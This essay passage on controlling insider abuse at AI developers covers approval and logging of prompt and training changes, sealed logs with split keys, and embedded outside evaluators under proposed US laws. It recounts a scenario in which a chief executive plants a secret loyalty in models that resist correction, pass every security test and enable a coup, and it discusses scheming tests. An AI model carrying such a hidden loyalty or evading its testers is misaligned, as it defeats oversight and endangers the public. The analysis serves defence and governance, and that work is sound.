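A large developer that counts only its own losses can be misled by the same arithmetic. If $2 billion of the $10 billion falls on the company and the rest on the public, the company's expected loss is $20 million a year. Recording then costs it $10 million and blocking $11 million, so it will prefer to record, although blocking is far better for society as a whole. This is an argument for a legal requirement to block.

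A 1% chance of losing $10 billion also has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100 million. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 billion has reason to spend more on prevention than the expected loss alone would justify.

### Prompts, training, unrestricted models and the log itself

Four other acts need a mixture of controls.

| Act | Will somebody notice in time? | Can the company undo it? | Can it punish the person? | What to block | What to record |
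| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the live prompt | Within minutes, if servers report what they loaded | The prompt, but not the answers users have read | Usually | New text without a colleague's approval | Full text, reason and approver, and any emergency return to an old version |
| Retraining a model | Perhaps never | Only by going back to an earlier model | Only if the record names the contributor, perhaps years later | Release without an independent review of data and code | Every training run and every contribution of data |
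| Using a helpful-only model | Only if somebody reads the conversation | Not once the person has learned something dangerous | Usually, but perhaps after the harm | The most dangerous subjects, outside approved projects | Every conversation |
| Switching off the log | Within minutes, if an outside party expects regular entries | No, because the missing entries never existed | Perhaps not, for lack of evidence | Any switch-off by one person | The request, sent to an outside party beforehand |

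Requiring approval for prompt changes takes little time, about five hours a week for a team that makes 20 changes. A company can also release each new prompt in stages to limit the harm from a bad change that gets past approval. If a chatbot has 100,000 conversations an hour and only 1% of them use the new prompt for the first hour, about 1,000 conversations contain Ruth's tip before anyone else looks at the results. Restoring the last approved prompt needs no new approval, so the night engineer can still do it alone.

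Retraining involves too many acts for a company to approve each one. If researchers run 2,000 experiments a month and each approval takes 15 minutes, approvals take 500 hours a month. Most of those experiments never leave the research cluster, so the company can record them and put its effort into reviewing the one step that makes a model available to others. Even 200 hours of review there would take less time than approving every experiment. The reviewers should concentrate on the training data, because auditors who only talk to a model can miss a loyalty that somebody planted in it.

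This release step has to include release inside the company. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test a new model for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend, before staff start using it. Otherwise an unreviewed, sabotaged model could help train its successor.

Most employees with a helpful-only model use it for legitimate tests, and requiring approval for every question would make the model useless. But an answer about making a pathogen can't be taken back, so the model should by default refuse questions on that subject, with exceptions for named people on named projects. Stix and colleagues similarly propose tiers of access to internal models, based on need and possibly on security clearance. They draw on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which also restrict who may handle a product before it reaches the market.

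Switching off the log is the clearest case for blocking, because it stops the records that the other rows depend on. The company also has to decide what happens when the log fails by accident. It could reasonably let the chatbot keep answering customers while the servers store their entries locally, but it should stop all copying of weights until the log works again. Otherwise an insider who wanted to copy the weights could crash the log first.

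Sorting acts one at a time can miss a dangerous combination, so a company should also consider the worst thing each employee could do with all of their permissions together. If that would cause more harm than the company could bear, it should move some of those permissions to somebody else. It may be acceptable for Ruth to edit prompts or to change the tests that look for faults, but if she can do both, she could hide a bad edit from the tests.

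### When the abuser runs the organisation

All this assumes that somebody with authority wants to notice the act, repair the damage and punish the person responsible. That assumption fails if the abuser is the chief executive.

An order that comes from the top through ordinary channels is not insider abuse in the sense used so far, because the organisation has approved it. But a leader who secretly uses the company's systems for a purpose the board never approved is abusing access in the same way as Ruth, and has far more access.

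In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the extreme case, in which a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. They argue that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI able to replace these people would remove that check. They think the danger is greatest from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

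In one Forethought scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The chief executive can then tell the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive, which may be unethical but not illegal. Those models build the same loyalty into their successors, and armed forces eventually buy robots that run on them. The robots pass every security test, then carry out a coup. All of this can happen without any employee knowing. Forethought adds that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the leader might not need to control a whole army.

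In the same month, Stix and colleagues raised a related worry that if AI rapidly improved itself inside a company, the company could accumulate power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

There are good reasons to think the scenario is unlikely. It requires AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and researchers disagree about whether and when that will arrive. AI has moved somewhat closer to that level since 2025. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes current models as solving complex problems independently and writing their own internal code. Governments would still have to make a series of decisions before machines that obey one company's models could replace soldiers.

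A planted loyalty might also fail for technical reasons. Training can have unintended effects, so a model taught to favour one person might behave oddly in unrelated conversations and reveal the plan. Later training might remove the loyalty unless the leader also taught the model to resist correction, and testers could notice that resistance. But the planted loyalty stayed narrow in Lamerton and Roger's small models, so side effects may not be much of an obstacle.

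Competition offers some protection too. A chief executive can't easily plant the same loyalty in rivals' models, so a government that buys from several developers can compare the models' answers and have one model check another's work. This protection disappears if one company gets far ahead of the rest.

Safeguards may help even against a leader who controls them. Forethought recommends security that is "robust against senior executives". It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed measures on the way to seizing power, but argues that the leader could not remove others alone, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. Measures that work efficiently and have broad support would be harder to abolish. Some leaders might also consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent.

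### Why the company's own log can't check its head

In the scenario, the chief executive instructs the AI researchers in ordinary language, and those messages are more promising to monitor than the AI's enormous output. A log that sealed each message as it was written could show exactly what the chief executive asked for.

But the company owns that log. The chief executive can dismiss the log manager, shorten how long the company keeps entries, or classify the project so that only three people may read about it. The chief executive can also abuse the system while following the rules. Ruth proposes a batch of training data because her superior told her to, Amir approves it for the same reason, and the log shows a proper request with two valid signatures. That record is complete and true, but it is of no use if the only people entitled to act on it report to the person who gave the order.

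The conditions for relying on a record therefore fail together when the chief executive commits the abuse, because even if staff notice, the chief executive decides whether to repair the damage and whom to punish. The record has to reach someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

### Moving the record outside

An outside witness prevents the chief executive from secretly changing past log entries, but never sees the entries and so cannot tell whether one records a coup or a harmless edit. The chief executive can also refuse to show anyone an incriminating entry.

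A company could address this problem by storing encrypted copies of the entries outside the company, with a way to read them without its consent. For example, it could split the decryption key into three parts, any two of which restore it, and give one each to the chair of the board, the external auditor and a regulator. No holder could then read the log alone, and the chief executive would have to persuade two of the three to keep it closed.

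The arrangement also needs an agreed trigger for opening the log, such as an employee's report or entries failing to arrive. Without one, each holder may wait for another to act. If the chief executive chose the board chair, the chair is hardly independent, so in practice the other two holders must both agree.

Regulators already receive reports, but the company writes them. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use, and think such reports may be one of the few ways to find these risks before they cause harm. They also point out that developers who have signed the EU's Code of Practice must tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which would cover the use of one generation to train the next. A chief executive with something to hide would leave out the incriminating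 part, and a regulator with only the report couldn't tell. The report becomes much more useful if the regulator can check it against a log that the company can't revise, because the regulator could then detect the omission and use it as evidence.

Employees know things that logs don't record, such as what the chief executive said in a corridor. Protection for whistleblowers is slowly spreading through American law. Tam's *United States*, a survey of the rules for developers, describes a Connecticut law that covers internal channels for reporting risks and protection for people who use them. An internal channel is of limited use if reports go no further than the chief executive's office.

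A sealed log can make whistleblowing safer. An employee who copies confidential files to prove a claim looks much like a thief and may have broken the law. If outsiders hold the log, the employee could instead point the regulator to a specific entry without copying anything.

Whistleblowing works best when a plan needs many people. If each participant independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, a plan with 20 participants has an 88% chance of being reported, and a plan with three has a 27% chance. The real figures would be lower because a leader would choose loyal participants. Forethought makes the same point about automation, since a leader whose weapons research needs no human workers has no workers who could reveal it. The protection that whistleblowers provide is therefore likely to weaken just as this scenario becomes feasible.

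### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works in the company's offices doesn't have to wait for an employee to come forward. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release, when the company may already have used it internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model can't reveal those. Apollo had been preparing to become such an evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

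In October 2026, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators the fullest access so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access like an employee's. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand the removal of customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the content.

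That right would matter a great deal if a chief executive abused the power to remove passages, because METR could at least tell the public that something was wrong. The evaluators could also store the log's latest fingerprint each day and demand a consistency proof the next day, which would take them almost no time.

Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. A sudden end would itself be a warning, provided that the contract allowed the evaluators to say why they had left.

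The small number of evaluators is a more immediate weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents. His objection applies most to a general audit. Six people could cover a short list of acts quite well, such as every model release and every change to the logging.

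OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but judges that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a September White House accord, which Altman and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. The Associated Press reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors. A White House group has since given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors.

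A voluntary programme depends on the consent of the people it might need to expose, so several proposals would make evaluators compulsory. The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Their outline, published on 19 November 2026, includes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The text of a discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

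The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Department's AI centre could also require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would mean that a chief executive still needed people to build the next model, which would preserve some of the potential whistleblowers whom automation removes.

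None of this is law. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, with one Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but most of the draft's provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed it in June 2027, the evaluators might not be in place until December 2028.

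A competing draft, which Anthropic gave to members of Congress, would also require regular outside reviews. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A model that secretly serves its developer's chief executive has not escaped control in the ordinary sense, so the government might not be able to block it unless the chief executive used it for a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

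On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, as Tam notes, but annual audits would come too late for most of the acts considered here.

Relying on government evaluators alone is risky. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI, and an evaluator who answers to the president can hardly act as a check on a president who is working with the company. Evaluators from several organisations, some outside government, would be harder for anyone to control.

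### The new insiders

Each of these remedies gives more people access to a company's secrets. A foreign intelligence service that can't recruit an engineer may recruit an evaluator, and an archive of the log outside the company is one more place to steal it from.

Splitting the key among several holders makes the log less likely to be exposed. If each holder has an independent 2% chance a year of leaking what they hold, giving one holder the whole key creates a 2% chance a year of exposure. With three holders and two parts needed, the chance falls to about 0.12%. The split also makes the log easier to open when necessary. If each holder has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable or unwilling, a single holder would be unavailable 10% of the time, but at least two of the three would be unavailable less than 3% of the time. These benefits shrink if one foreign intelligence service targets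 all three holders, or if they all use the same software.

Evaluators are privileged users, and the company can apply the same rule to them as to its own staff. They need to read risk assessments and log entries, and a record of what they opened is usually enough for that. They also need to question models, which they can do under the same limits as employees who use a helpful-only version. They don't need to copy weights or change a prompt, so the company can block both completely, which it can't do with Ruth. A sealed log of the evaluators' own access, with copies on both sides, also protects them if the company accuses them of a leak.

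Anthropic guards against leaks from its outside evaluators in two ways. METR's team is walled off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also withholds the architecture of its models, because evaluators may work for its competitors too. These precautions are sensible, but they create a gap in the oversight of the company's leaders. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. If the evaluators suspected someone at the top, that person might be able to refuse them those details.
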